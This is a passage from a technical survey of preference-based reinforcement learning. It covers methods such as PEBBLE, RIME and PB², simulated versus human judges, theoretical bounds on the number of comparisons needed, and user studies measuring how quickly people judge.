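Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, with budgets of 400, 700 and 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per setting. They rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, a newer learning algorithm, and gave it 1,400 or 2,100 comparisons. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. The older method did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100. Because each method was measured against its own learning algorithm, soft actor-critic's faster learning can't by itself explain PEBBLE's success.

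The robot-arm tasks needed far more feedback. PEBBLE again matched training on the true reward in all six, but it used from 2,500 comparisons up to 50,000 for tasks such as opening a drawer or sweeping a ball into a hole. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours. The clips in these tasks were only 10 steps long, and the starting and goal positions changed at random, which may explain part of the difference. The well-known figures of a few hundred or a thousand comparisons apply to walking and running tasks.

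PEBBLE also had a much larger share of behaviour judged than the Atari experiments of 2017, where the share was about half of one per cent. For the walker and the cheetah, the largest budget of questions came in ten rounds of 140, spaced 20,000 steps apart. Each question showed two clips of 50 steps, so the questions covered up to 140,000 steps of behaviour while the robot took about 200,000. PEBBLE saves human effort mainly by making the robot learn from less experience, and a large part of that experience is judged. Any training after the last round used a reward model that received no new answers.

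To find out which changes mattered, the researchers added them one at a time on the four-legged robot. Relabelling improved performance a lot, and the exploration phase improved both learning speed and the final result. The exploration phase also helped the older method on two of the three robots. The reward model learned more from comparing clips than from comparing single steps.

The researchers also ran small trials in which they judged the robots' behavior themselves, spending at most an hour on each. They used 50 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, 50 to teach a cart to swing a pole, and 200 to teach the four-legged robot to wave a front leg. The 2017 backflip had taken 900 comparisons. As in 2017, the judges knew the system well.

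One of these trials shows a weakness in simulated judging. The benchmark's reward for the walker gives the maximum score to a robot that walks on one leg. The researchers used 200 comparisons to train the robot to walk on both legs. A simulated judge based on the benchmark's reward would not have counted the one-legged walk as a fault.

### Simulated judges that make mistakes

The judge in PEBBLE's main experiments never erred. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, made simulated judging less perfect by writing a program with adjustable faults. It follows the Bradley–Terry model, except that it multiplies the difference between the clips' true rewards by a number β, and earlier steps count less if the judge is short-sighted. The number β sets how consistent the judge is. At zero it answers at random, and as β grows it picks the better clip ever more reliably. The researchers used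 six settings:

| Judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Picks the better clip, but reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip earns much |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Reduces the weight of each step by 10% for every step that follows it |

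Under the last rule, the first step of a 50-step clip counts only about 0.5% as much as the last step. The thresholds for skips and ties rise as the policy improves. For example, if the policy earns 500 points over a 1,000-step episode, an average 50-step clip earns 25 points, and the Equal judge declares a tie when two clips are within 2.5 points of each other.

On two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE beat the rebuilt 2017 method in most settings, with the largest gains on the arm. On the four-legged robot, feedback from the judges that declared ties or skipped questions led to better performance than feedback from the Oracle. This is plausible because an Oracle has to choose even when two clips are almost equally good, which trains the reward model to exaggerate a trivial difference.

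Wrong answers often made both methods perform much worse. The reward model assumes that judges behave like the Stochastic judge, so poor results with that judge came from noise in its answers, not from a mistaken assumption about it. Lee and colleagues also tried softening the answers during training, as Christiano and colleagues had done to allow for random answers, but it helped very little.

Cheng and colleagues published the scores PEBBLE reached as the rate of reversed answers rose, averaged over five runs:

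| Task and number of comparisons | No errors | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Four-legged robot, 2,000 | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Pressing a button, 10,000 | 100% | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Hammering, 20,000 | 37% | 37% | 20% | 16% |

The first two rows give points out of a possible 1,000, and the others give success rates. Doubling the number of comparisons helped the walker but made little difference for the four-legged robot or the button task when at least a fifth of the answers were wrong. Wrong answers had much larger effects here than Ibarz and colleagues saw in Atari, where error rates of 5% to 10% hardly mattered in most games.

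Errors also changed which method looked best. MRN is a successor to PEBBLE that adjusts its reward model according to how well the policy's value estimates fit the judge's answers. With perfect answers, MRN succeeded at hammering 67% of the time and PEBBLE 37%. Averaged over the five error rates, MRN's success rate fell to 6% and PEBBLE's to 26%. Results varied a great deal between runs, but once judges made mistakes, PEBBLE had a higher average than MRN and two other successors on all six tasks. Researchers had designed these successors to learn more from each answer, which seems to make each wrong answer more harmful.

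### Filtering out suspicious answers

Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, tries to detect wrong answers. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so an answer to which the reward model assigns a very low probability is more likely to be a mistake.

If the reward model gives every correct answer a probability of at least 61%, it gives the reversed answer to the same question at most 39%. RIME uses this to set a moving threshold on surprise, which is higher the less likely the reward model considered an answer. The threshold is based on the largest surprise among the answers RIME kept in the previous update. RIME keeps answers below the threshold and leaves out those above it, except that it reverses any answer the reward model gave less than one chance in a thousand and trains on the reversed version.

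A new reward model can't detect mistaken preference labels, so RIME first trains it to predict the reward used for exploration. This gives the filter for mistaken labels a better starting point and stops the policy from losing what it learned during exploration.

Across the five error rates, RIME averaged 838 points on the walker to PEBBLE's 692, and 416 on the four-legged robot to PEBBLE's 209. On the button-pressing task, RIME succeeded 86% of the time and PEBBLE 50%. The two methods were about equal on the cheetah.

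When a policy finds a way to exploit the reward model, the judge's correction is an answer to which the reward model assigns a very low probability, so RIME's filter might discard it or even reverse it. Cheng and colleagues partly allow for this by raising the threshold when the amount of surprise varies a lot, as it tends to when the policy reaches new situations. But their experiments used reversed answers to measure resistance to random mistakes, and a method could do well on that measure while becoming slower to learn from corrections.

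### Which clips to ask about, and when

Simulated judges are well suited to testing rules for choosing questions, since the experimenter can repeat the same training run with each rule. The benefit of a rule depends on the task. In the PEBBLE experiments, choosing pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain worked better than random choice on the four-legged robot and generally on the harder arm tasks, but made no difference on the walker, the cheetah or the two easiest arm tasks.

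Lee and colleagues compared six rules for choosing which clips the judge would compare, using the four-legged robot in B-Pref. The two rules based only on uncertainty did best. A rule that chose clips as different from one another as possible was no better than random choice and took longer to run. The uncertainty rules also produced more ties than the others when the judge was allowed to declare them, but the policies still learned more, so a tie on a difficult pair can apparently be worth more than a clear preference on an easy one.

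B-Pref also varied the timing of questions while keeping their total number fixed. One schedule had the same number in every round, another had twice as many at the start and fewer later, and a third had half as many at the start and more later. Changing the schedule brought no large gain in most tasks. This is consistent with the 2017 Pong experiment, in which collecting all the answers before training led to endless rallies, because all three B-Pref schedules continued to collect answers as the policy learned. Together, the results suggest that the exact distribution of questions matters less than having some feedback at each stage.

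In all of these schedules, the simulated judge answered every question before training resumed, so feedback never arrived after the policy had moved on from the behaviour being judged. Researchers could easily delay a simulated judge's answers by 20,000 or 100,000 steps and measure how much this harms learning, which would help fill the gap left by the human experiments.

Researchers have paid more attention to the related problem that clips can be out of date when the judge sees them. PEBBLE draws its questions from everything the robot has done, including behaviour it has abandoned. A later method, QPA, draws them only from recent behaviour and trains the policy more often on recent experience. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue in *PB²* that this selection is too narrow, because the judge sees only variations of what the policy already does and the reward model learns nothing about better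 alternatives.

Results from another group give some support to this view. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on six robot-arm tasks, with five runs of each. After a million steps, both averaged a 53% success rate. QPA did much better at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) and much worse at closing a window (26% against 60%). Using recent clips therefore seems to help on some tasks but is not a general solution.

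### Newer ways to save comparisons

SENIOR, the method Ni and colleagues proposed, selects pairs of clips that a person could compare easily. It draws random pairs and keeps those in which the robot's hand moves a lot, since choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty may select clips in which almost nothing happens. From these it picks pairs in which the hand moves in clearly different directions. SENIOR also gives the robot a bonus for visiting places that are common in the clips from past comparisons but rare in its recent experience. The bonus shrinks as training goes on.

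Adding SENIOR raised the average success rate on the six tasks from 53% to 86% for PEBBLE and from 54% to 97% for MRN. In a separate test on locking a door and opening a window, the smallest budget Ni and colleagues used was 150 comparisons, which would take a person about ten minutes.

The simulated judge in these tests used the exact rewards, so its answers were no more accurate on pairs that are easy to tell apart by eye. The improvement must have come from the exploration bonus and from more informative clips for training the reward model. If people make fewer mistakes on pairs that are easy to tell apart, SENIOR could help even more with human judges than these figures suggest, but tests with an error-free judge can't show this.

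PB², the method of Driss and colleagues, trains several policies at once. One maximises only the learned reward. The others receive a bonus for behaving distinctively enough that a separate network can identify which policy produced a given state. They receive it only while their own learned reward stays above a set fraction of the first policy's. The judge then compares clips from different policies, which are easier to tell apart.

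To test this, Driss and colleagues used a simulated judge that answers inconsistently when two clips have similar total rewards. This is more realistic than reversing answers at random, because people also find close pairs hardest. The researchers report that existing methods got much worse with this judge and that PB² declined considerably less, including in navigation tasks with very few comparisons. They also found that reward models trained on the same answers varied surprisingly little. When each policy followed its own reward model, a scheme related to one with mathematical guarantees, the policies explored no better than QPA. This may be one reason disagreement among reward models has been an unreliable guide to choosing questions.

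Other methods need fewer comparisons because they start from a hand-written reward. A residual reward model keeps the written formula and learns a correction to it from the judge's answers, so the number of comparisons saved depends on how much of the formula is already right. Preference-Based Reward Repair similarly uses comparisons to correct a written reward that has led to unwanted behaviour. For the one-legged walker, the formula already rewards moving forward and staying upright, so the comparisons would mainly need to add a reward for using both legs.

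### Where people and the formula disagree

All these results assume that a simulated judge that reads the true reward is a reasonable substitute for a person. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested this by collecting human and simulated answers for the same tasks, with the researchers themselves as the human judges. Disagreement between the two was "quite high across all tasks". Since the simulated judge always chose the clip with the higher total reward, a person who disagreed with it preferred the clip with the lower one.

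Examples show why people disagree with the simulated judge. In one pair of clips, the simulated judge chose a four-legged robot that was nearer the goal of a maze but had flipped over, while the person chose the robot that was still on its feet. In another, the simulated judge did not account for a walking robot falling. Some of the disagreement came from the instructions, which told the human judges to mark down robots that fell or moved abnormally, even if they had travelled further. But people would probably want robots to stay upright and move normally even without those instructions, and the simulated judge's formula left this out.

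The choice of judge changed the ranking of reward models. Kim and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, one with a memory of earlier steps, and their own Preference Transformer, which also learns how much weight each moment in a clip deserves. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, these were the average results on four walking and hopping tasks, with eight runs of each:

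| Reward model | Simulated answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| With memory | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Preference Transformer | 80.1 | 83.7 |

A researcher with only the simulated answers would have chosen the model with memory. The scores are calculated with the benchmark's formula, so policies trained on human answers are at a disadvantage wherever human preferences differ from the formula. That makes Preference Transformer's result more impressive, but it also means the lower scores of the other two models don't prove that they learned the judges' preferences poorly.

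Preference Transformer's largest advantage with human answers was in the maze tasks, where the evidence is weaker because the benchmark had a bug. An, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* that the recorded behaviour came from robots heading for goals that changed at random, while the test always used the same goal. When they corrected this, one standard algorithm's success rate in a medium-sized maze fell from 62% to 1.5%, even though it had access to the true reward.

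An and colleagues left the mazes out of their study, which trained policies directly on preferences without a reward model. They also found differences between the judges, but unexpectedly, one combination of Preference Transformer with a standard learning algorithm did much worse with simulated answers than with human ones. The other two methods performed about the same with both. They concluded that researchers shouldn't treat the two kinds of answers as interchangeable. Simulated judges don't always make a method look better than human judges would, so we can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from the results.

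### Students teaching a backflip

Studies that used both simulated and human judges offer the best reply to this objection. After their simulated tests, Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. The students knew the goal but got no other guidance. Each trained one robot with RIME and one with PEBBLE, giving 100 comparisons to each in rounds of 10. The program shuffled the clips from both robots so the students didn't know which method they were using.

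RIME did significantly better than PEBBLE and learned to do several backflips in a row. It had also beaten PEBBLE in the simulated tests. The experiment is small, with five judges and one task, but its blind, side-by-side design makes it more convincing than trials in which researchers judge their own method.

The simulated tests were a much less accurate guide to how many errors a method can tolerate. The students' answers differed from a hand-written backflip reward's in nearly 40% of cases. When Cheng and colleagues reversed 40% of simulated answers at random, RIME failed on the cheetah, and at 45% it failed on the walker, even with ten times as many comparisons. The tasks differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the students' disagreements were probably less harmful than random errors. People tend to disagree with a formula when the two options are nearly equal, where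 a wrong answer does little harm, or because they consistently want something else, which a reward model can learn.

It is also doubtful that all these disagreements were errors. The formula came from the 2017 work, and its designers had found the backflip it produced less elegant than the one they taught by comparison. Some of the students may have shared that preference.

Each student spent about 20 minutes on the task, but only about 5 of those minutes judging clips. They spent the rest waiting for the robots to train and for the program to prepare new clips. The program also stopped whenever it needed answers, so the policy could not keep training while it waited for the student's judgments.

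## Mathematical results on how many comparisons are needed

A mathematical proof applies to every task that meets its assumptions, including tasks nobody has tried, while an experiment shows how many comparisons one method needed on one task. Some proofs give the minimum number of comparisons that any method needs, and others guarantee that a particular method will succeed with enough comparisons.

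### The one-bit limit

The simplest lower bound comes from counting possible sequences of answers. Each comparison has two possible answers, so identifying the true reward function among M equally likely candidates takes at least log₂ M comparisons. With a million candidates, 19 comparisons are too few because they have only 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible sequences of answers, and each candidate must have its own. Twenty comparisons have 1,048,576, which is just enough if every answer is correct and every question splits the remaining candidates in half.

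Errors make each answer worth less. If a judge is wrong with probability p, independently each time, an answer carries at most

1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits.

With p = 0.1, an answer carries at most 1 − 0.332 − 0.137 = 0.531 bits. Identifying one of a million candidates requires log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits, and 19.93 / 0.531 = 37.5, so the minimum rises to about 38 answers. With p = 0.4, an answer carries at most 0.029 bits, and the minimum is almost 690.

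The backflip students disagreed with the written reward in nearly 40% of cases. If those disagreements had been random errors, each student's 100 answers would have carried only about three bits of information in total, enough to choose between eight candidates. The robot learned backflips anyway, which supports the view that the disagreements weren't all random.

It takes more answers to tell apart behaviours that are nearly equal. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives the minimum number of answers needed to identify the better of two behaviours with at most a 5% risk of error. The minimum is 20 if judges pick the better one 60% of the time, and 81 if they pick it 55% of the time. A policy loses little reward by choosing wrongly between two behaviours that are almost equally good, so most proofs measure how much reward the policy loses, not whether every ranking is right.

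### A guarantee for a fixed set of comparisons

Most of the theory assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For a walking robot, the reward might be twice the speed plus the uprightness minus half the energy used. The theory also assumes that judges answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the program has to learn the weights from their answers.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied this problem for policies that make one choice per situation, as a chatbot does when it writes a response. Their method fits the weights to comparisons collected in advance. It then chooses a policy cautiously, marking down behaviour about which the comparisons reveal little. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

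shortfall ≤ C · √[ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ] · K

K = ‖ (Σ + λI)^(−1/2) · (φ* − v) ‖

The symbols have these meanings:

- The shortfall is how much less true reward the learned policy earns than the best policy, on average per situation.
- n is the number of comparisons, d the number of features, and δ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails.
- B is the greatest possible length of the list of weights, treated as a vector, and L is the same for the features. No reward can be larger than L times B.
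- γ = 1 / (2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)). It reflects how little the judge's answers respond to a change in reward when one option is already much better.
- Σ is a d-by-d matrix that records how much the compared behaviours differed in each feature and combination of features. It averages the products of these differences over all comparisons.
- φ* is the average of the features that the best policy produces, and v is a reference point that the analyst can choose, such as the most common features in the data.
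- λ is a small positive number that keeps the formula finite if the compared behaviours never differed in some feature, and I is the identity matrix. If they differed in every feature and combination, λ can be zero.
- K measures coverage, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the other quantities.

When λ is zero, the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of at most ε is proportional to K²(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²ε²). Halving the permitted shortfall quadruples the number of comparisons, and doubling the number of features, d, roughly doubles it if K stays the same. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, every method needs a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to d/ε².

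The range of rewards has a much larger effect:

| Largest possible reward (LB) | Factor 1/γ² in the number of comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 |
| 3 | 490 |
| 5 | 22,600 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge picks an option that is 5 points better 99.3% of the time and one that is 10 points better 99.995% of the time. Telling these two differences apart takes hundreds of answers, although the second is twice as large.

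### Coverage

A set of comparisons has good coverage of a policy if the compared behaviours differed in the features that matter to that policy. Suppose 1,000 comparisons measure two features of a robot's behaviour, posture and running style. In 990 of them, the clips differ only in posture, by one unit, because they come from an early policy that mostly flails. In the other 10, they differ only in running style, also by one unit. The matrix Σ then has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

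If the best policy differs from the reference point by one unit of posture, K is 1/√0.99, or about 1. If it differs by one unit of running style, K is 1/√0.01, or 10. The guarantee depends on n/K², so for choosing a running style, the 1,000 comparisons give only the guarantee that 10 would give if K were 1.

Comparisons of behaviour that the policy never shows again are therefore often of little use, unless the old and new behaviour vary in the same features. For example, a running robot can still fall over, so the 990 comparisons of posture still have some use.

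If no clips had differed in running style, K would grow without limit as λ shrank, and more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. A proof for a fixed dataset therefore has to assume that the dataset covers the best policy. Developers can't easily check this because they don't yet know what the best policy does.

Poor coverage is dangerous because training favors actions with high estimated rewards. Zhu and colleagues constructed a four-action problem where a program that fits the weights in the usual way and takes the action with the highest estimated reward has an average shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons it uses. On the same problem, the cautious method's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The researchers say their analysis gives a theoretical reason for the KL penalty used with language models.

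### Regret and the choice of questions

If feedback continues during training, the program can improve its coverage by trying new behaviour. Some of that behaviour will be bad, and regret measures the cost. Suppose that in each round t the program runs two policies so that a judge can compare the results. The regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σ [ V* − (V_t + V'_t) / 2 ], summed over rounds 1 to T.

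Here V* is the expected true reward of the best policy, and V_t and V'_t are the expected true rewards of the two policies the program ran in round t. If the program never improves, regret grows in proportion to T. In many published guarantees, regret grows as √T, so the average loss per round falls as 1/√T and is a tenth as large after 10,000 rounds as after 100.

Low regret doesn't imply that the program has learned the reward accurately. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a regret bound for one set of available policies generally doesn't transfer to another set, whereas accurate weights do. In practice, the frozen Atari reward models of Ibarz and colleagues had each trained one policy successfully, but some then gave misleading rewards to a new one.

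*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that keeps all the candidate functions that fit the answers so far well enough. In each round, it asks the judge a question only if these candidates disagree about the best action. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it asks at most d²/Δ² questions, where Δ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other and d measures the complexity of the set of candidates. With d = 10, this limit is 400 questions for a margin of 0.5 and 10,000 for a margin of 0.1. If the margin is tiny, the only guarantee left is that the program asks at most once per round.

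### Random exploration, batches and optimal design

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved guarantees for tasks with many steps, where the judge compares whole runs. Their more practical algorithm works as follows:

1. The program fits the reward weights to all the answers it has.
2. It draws random weights from a bell curve around this estimate. The curve is wider for features on which it has few comparisons.
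3. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy for the random weights. The program runs this policy and pairs the result with a run from a policy trained on the latest estimate.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, storing the pairs without asking about them, until they would add enough information.
5. It selects the most informative pairs, sends them to the judge as one batch, and returns to step 1.

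The random weights make the program explore. Many earlier algorithms instead add a bonus for uncertain behaviour, but finding the policy that maximises this bonus is computationally intractable even in small problems with known rules. With random weights, the program only has to solve an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem each time. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a regret bound for an even simpler program, which follows its current estimate without a bonus.

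Step 5 uses optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing informative measurements. The program keeps a matrix V, which starts as the identity matrix and adds up the products that Σ averages. The program measures information by the determinant of V. In the example of the running robot, V has 991 and 11 on its diagonal, so the determinant is 10,901. Another comparison of posture raises it by 0.1%, to 992 × 11 = 10,912, while another comparison of running style raises it by 9%, to 991 × 12 = 11,892. The program repeatedly picks the pair that raises the determinant most. It can stop early once the selected pairs provide as much information as asking about every stored pair once.

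With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most a constant times

√[ (1 + c) · κ · d³ · T · log(dT/δ)³ ]

κ is a penalty for the range of rewards, similar to 1/γ in the earlier bound, and c sets how much information has to build up before the next batch. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a simpler version of the algorithm that only explores needs a number of rounds proportional to κd³/ε² to find a policy within ε of the best, so doubling the number of features, d, multiplies the rounds by eight. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues attribute one of the three factors of d to random exploration.

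The number of batches grows much more slowly than the number of rounds. It is at most

d / log(1 + c) · log(1 + T(LH)² / (λd))

where H is the effective length of a run. With d = 10 and c, λ and LH all equal to 1, this allows about 100 batches in 10,000 rounds and about 166 in a million. Several judges can answer the questions in a batch at the same time. But this doesn't guarantee fewer questions. The researchers note that in the worst case √T regret requires a number of comparisons proportional to T.

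The experiments tested the algorithm on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, with a simulated judge and ten runs of each version. Every version did about as well as training on the true reward. The version with optimal design did best and used significantly fewer comparisons than the others. No version used more than 150 comparisons, while ordinary training used the true reward 4.9 million times. This contrast overstates the saving, because the policies still trained in the simulator between rounds, using the learned reward. The method therefore needed few judgements, but it may not have reduced the amount of simulated experience.

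No one could have predicted this success from the theorem. In the simplest case for the version that only explores, with one feature, one step and rewards between −1 and 1, the shortfall can't exceed 2. But with δ at 0.05, the constants in the proof give an upper bound of about 6,000 after 30 rounds. These bounds show how the number of comparisons grows, but they are poor estimates of the number itself.

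### Newer guarantees

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to show that good coverage makes learning faster. In their worst-case bound, the part of the regret due to exploration grows as d√T. If every round's comparisons vary all the features by at least g on average, this part grows as √(dT/g), plus a term that doesn't depend on T.

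Under the paper's assumptions, the theorem's rate of √(dT/g) is no faster than d√T, except perhaps in the logarithms. The squared differences across all d features must add up to at most 1, so g can't be larger than 1/d. At that value √(dT/g) equals d√T, and for smaller values it is worse. The method did, however, perform slightly better than competing methods in most tests with a reward model as judge.

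Researchers have made more progress on the range of rewards. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model algorithm whose regret grows as √T but includes the factor exp(2r + r/β). Here r limits the size of the reward weights, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With r = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 163,000. A refinement by Li and Yan avoids the exponential factor when the program chooses from a fixed list of responses. It compares responses from successive versions of the policy and updates the baseline used in training, but its regret grows slightly faster, as T^0.52 when β = 0.1.

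### If judges want different things

All these guarantees assume that every comparison reflects the same fixed reward. If half the judges prefer short answers and half prefer detailed ones, the reward model will learn to score the two equally. More comparisons will only make this estimate more precise, even though it matches no judge's preference. If judges change their minds during training, their old comparisons will also bias the estimate towards a reward that no longer applies.

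Xing looked for signs of this kind of failure in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. If each model has a single reward, preferences can't run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. More generally, the strengths of the preferences have to add up consistently around any loop. The inconsistent part made up 4.2% of the variation, a small but statistically significant excess over the average of 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The votes combine many people and prompts, which can produce inconsistency even if each person is consistent.

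Differences between people can matter more when a system serves individual users. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* that a physiotherapist and a patient who ask the same question about back pain need different answers. Learning a separate reward for each person from scratch would multiply the number of questions by the number of people. Their program first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. The one-bit limit still holds, but this leaves fewer bits to learn about each new user. The program then asks the new user five direct questions, for example about how much detail they want. In tests with simulated users, its answers matched the users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a program that learned what to ask by reinforcement learning.

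### If errors take another form

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split between judges means that two behaviours are equally good. Xing points out that judges may also split evenly because an important difference is hard to see, in which case even a large number of answers may give no information about the true reward. Some methods for choosing questions, including PEBBLE's, favour pairs where each behaviour has a predicted chance near 50% of being preferred, so many of their questions could be about pairs with hard-to-see differences. If judges partly notice a difference, the number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of their attention, so judges with a third of the attention would need to give about nine times as many answers.

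Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most judges are right about every pair. In Xing's example, behaviour A is better than B, which is better than C. About 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because the fault in C is obvious only next to B. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A, because it has to give each behaviour a single score and B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. More comparisons in the same proportions don't correct this.

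A consistent bias, such as slightly favoring a familiar format, can be harder to detect because the raters' choices may still fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Detecting it requires evidence other than the comparisons.

### If the reward has another shape

A program given the right features only has to learn their weights. If judges care about something the features leave out, such as whether a claim is true, no number of comparisons will produce the right reward. Neural networks partly avoid this problem by learning their own features, but the proofs don't directly apply to them. Chen and colleagues write that existing guarantees are still far from covering the deep networks developers use.

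Zhang, Tang and colleagues represented each language-model response with 512 features, and 512³ is about 134 million. Sekhari and colleagues report that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, used only around 30,000 pieces of feedback. Starting from a pretrained model probably makes the problem much easier than the worst case, but the theory doesn't yet explain by how much.

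Tests of the theorems often use problems that satisfy the assumptions, so they don't show whether the results hold when the assumptions fail. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a √T regret bound for correcting a faulty written reward. The paper tests the bound on three small, randomly generated problems with known rules, a linear reward, and answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

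### From comparisons to loop time

In these formulas, T counts rounds rather than time. The guarantee is the same whether an answer takes a second or a month, because the program waits for it. In the experiment with the cart and pole, all 30 rounds took 2 minutes and 50 seconds with the simulated judge. At the 3 to 5 seconds per comparison that contractors needed in 2017, a person would have taken 8 to 13 minutes just to give the 150 answers.

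The number of batches is more closely related to time, since the program can't use a batch until its answers come back. If each of the 100 batches in the earlier example took six hours, like the labelling rounds in the 2018 Atari study, the process would take 25 days. With weekly deliveries from a labelling company, the same number of comparisons would take almost two years.

Regret also doesn't account for the time spent waiting for feedback, because it counts the loss from each round once, however long the round lasts. A chatbot that stays in use while judges review a batch can repeat the same mistake with thousands of users before the next round begins.

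## Studies of how fast and how well people judge

The proofs assume that judges err in a fixed pattern, and they count answers rather than minutes. Several user studies from 2025 and 2026 measured people as they made judgments. The studies are small, and one relied mainly on a single labeller, but together with the earlier figures they show that the pace of judging varies almost fortyfold between tasks. They also suggest that how a program asks for feedback can matter as much as how often it asks.

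### How many answers fit into an hour

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) showed videos of a robot fetching objects in a kitchen to ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. The researchers wanted to learn how fast the robot should move, how often it should notify the user and how far away it should stop. Each participant tried three ways of expressing these preferences, in varying order.

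Covering every pair of settings required 153 comparisons. Participants had finished about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. At that rate, 82 an hour or 44 seconds each, the full set would have taken almost two hours. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds, and commenting freely by speech or typing took 6 minutes 16 seconds. A language model then turned the comments into rules for the robot, and participants mostly approved of the result.

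Participants completed about the same number of comparisons (41, give or take 2) although their impairments differed a lot, so the length of the videos probably limited their speed more than the effort of answering did. The test also put comparisons at a disadvantage, because a program that chose its questions would not have needed all 153. Since nobody finished the comparisons, Shankar and colleagues couldn't check whether comments produced better robot behaviour. Still, a method that needs several hundred answers is impractical for these users.

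Able-bodied users can be slow too if the options take time to examine. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) asked 25 people to design signals for a small home robot, such as the sound and head movement that mean "I am searching". Participants could pick a favourite from three options that the program proposed, or browse up to a hundred options and try any that looked interesting. Picking a favourite took 27 seconds on average and trying an option took 9, which gives 133 picks or 400 tries an hour.

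Picking a signal is stronger evidence of what someone wants than trying it out, because a pick places one option above two others, while people also try things out of curiosity. Dennler and colleagues therefore used try-outs to learn which features of a signal people pay attention to, rather than treating them as preferences. When 42 new people ranked signals, reward models built on these features gave the most accurate estimates of their preferences over 100 comparisons in 13 of 15 tests. Browsing that users do anyway can apparently reduce the number of questions later users have to answer.

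Feedback that is quicker to give can be less useful per minute of a labeller's time. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) reports how long one labeller took to give two kinds of feedback for a car-racing game. Labelling a single moment as good, neutral or unsafe took 1.66 seconds, or about 2,170 labels an hour. Comparing two clips took 7.09 seconds, or 508 comparisons an hour. But after 20 minutes of either kind of feedback, the cars trained on comparisons drove considerably better than the car trained on labels.

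The table compares these figures with two earlier ones, for the contractors of 2017 and the lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues. The last column gives the cost at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

| Judges and task | Seconds per answer | Answers per hour | Wages per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, pairs of game or robot clips | 3 to 5 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.6 to 1.0 cents |
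| One labeller, pairs of car-racing clips | 7 | 508 | 1.4 cents |
| Home users, best of three robot signals | 27 | 133 | 5.4 cents |
| Adults with paralysis, pairs of robot videos | 44 | 82 | 8.8 cents |
| Lawyers, pairs of legal documents | 115 | 31 | 23 cents |

These figures leave out the time people spend waiting for the program. Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested an older method, ReQueST, which computes the clips it expects to be most informative. Each clip took 3 minutes 14 seconds to compute. For the version that drove best with the fewest crashes, the labeller would have waited about 242 minutes and labelled for only 102. The students who taught a robot to do backflips also spent most of their session waiting.

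To avoid the wait, Kazantzidis and colleagues had a person drive the car for five minutes in a learned simulator and then cut clips from those drives. The person gave all the comparisons before the car drove by itself. This kind of offline feedback had failed on Pong in 2017. It probably worked here because the person drove well but also left the road on purpose, so the comparisons covered both skilled driving and the main mistakes.

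### Getting more from each question

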